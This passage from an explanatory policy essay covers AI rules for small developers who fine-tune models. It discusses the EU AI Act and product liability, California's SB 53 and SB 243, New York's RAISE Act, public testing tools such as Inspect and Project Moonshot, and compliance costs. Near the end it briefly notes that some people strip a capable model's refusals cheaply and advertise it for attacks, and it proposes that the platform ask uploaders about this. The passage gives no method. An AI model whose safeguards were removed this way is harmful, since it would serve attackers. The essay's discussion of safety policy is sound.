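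For most breaches, the AI Act also caps small firms' fines at the lower of a fixed sum and a share of turnover, while the cap for larger firms is the higher of the two. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment, until as late as December 2027. It didn't propose postponing the duties on general-purpose models. A startup selling a hiring tool needs to check which date now applies.

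The furniture company does have to tell customers that they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. Product liability may be a bigger concern. New EU rules, which apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and don't require an injured person to prove that the seller was careless. If the assistant advises a customer to leave out a wall bracket and the wardrobe falls on them, the company could be liable whatever its size. Courts haven't yet decided how far these rules extend to bad advice. The rules exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a business, so a hobbyist who gives away an adapter is exempt, but that exemption doesn't protect a company that builds the adapter into a paid product.

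### California, New York and the federal government

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, over 200 million times what the furniture company used. They must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The law counts the compute the developer itself used, so fine-tuning someone else's very large model doesn't make a small team subject to it.

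Amendments agreed when the governor signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 brought it much closer to SB 53. The act covers large developers with revenue above $500 million and requires them to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

SB 243, another California law in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which people talk to for company rather than to get something done. Operators must have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide, and people harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law has no threshold for compute or revenue, so a two-person startup that runs a role-play service on an uncensored model has to comply just as a large company does. Of these American laws, it probably matters most to small developers, because whether it applies depends on what the product does to people.

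No federal statute sets safety duties for people who fine-tune open-weight models. Federal testing concentrates on the most capable systems, and nobody will ask to examine a furniture company's assistant before launch. But general consumer law still applies, and if the company advertises the assistant as safe for children without having checked, the Federal Trade Commission can treat the claim as deceptive.

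### Help from public bodies

The most useful public help is free software. Companies and individuals in any country can use Inspect, the British government's testing framework. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, has ready-made versions of many public benchmarks, so engineers don't have to write code for each one. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation offers Project Moonshot, a free program that combines benchmarks with red-teaming and is somewhat easier for a team without a machine-learning specialist.

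Other help depends on a developer's location and type of organisation. The AI Act requires EU countries to set up regulatory sandboxes, where companies can develop and test systems under a regulator's supervision. Small firms get priority and normally pay nothing. The EU's AI Factories give startups and small companies time on public supercomputers. In the United States, the National AI Research Resource pilot offers computing to researchers and teachers, which may suit an academic group but not the furniture company. California is planning a public computing cluster called CalCompute, but SB 53 only set up a group to design it.

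Public bodies also publish test results. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation released an assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking skills on 17 September 2026, as Fasano and colleagues note. A startup choosing a base model can read it for free, and the testers don't sell a competing product. But such assessments cover only a handful of famous models. None of these programmes lets a hobbyist submit a derivative and get back a safety score for free, so small teams mostly get tools and still have to do the testing themselves.

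### Costs of duties and gaps left by exemptions

The before-and-after comparison takes one engineer about a week. A legal duty to run it would be a modest expense for the furniture company, which sells a service and can be sued over that service. If the same duty applied to all 3 million models on Hugging Face, the comparisons would take more than 60,000 person-years. Most of those models are experiments that hardly anyone uses, and their makers would stop publishing.

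Paperwork is also a worse use of a small firm's resources than testing, because describing a test protects no one unless the test is run. A large company can spread the cost of a compliance lawyer over millions of customers, but a team of three would probably have to give the paperwork to the engineer who would otherwise be testing the model.

The present exemptions are too broad. They make sense for a student who publishes a translation model, but they treat someone who removes a powerful model's safeguards and advertises the result for attacks the same way. Lowering the compute thresholds wouldn't separate the two, because removing refusals takes less compute than many harmless projects. A rule would have to address the removal itself or the uploader's stated purpose for the model.

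Hugging Face could easily ask each uploader of a language model whether they had deliberately weakened its refusals and whether they had tested it since. Answering would take a minute. A company would learn something useful before building on a stranger's derivative, and moderators would have a much clearer reason to remove a model whose uploader had lied. Many people would answer carelessly, and those who openly advertise uncensored models would say they had weakened the refusals. The platform could then put the models with weakened refusals behind a login, leave them out of its recommendations, and review the most capable ones first.
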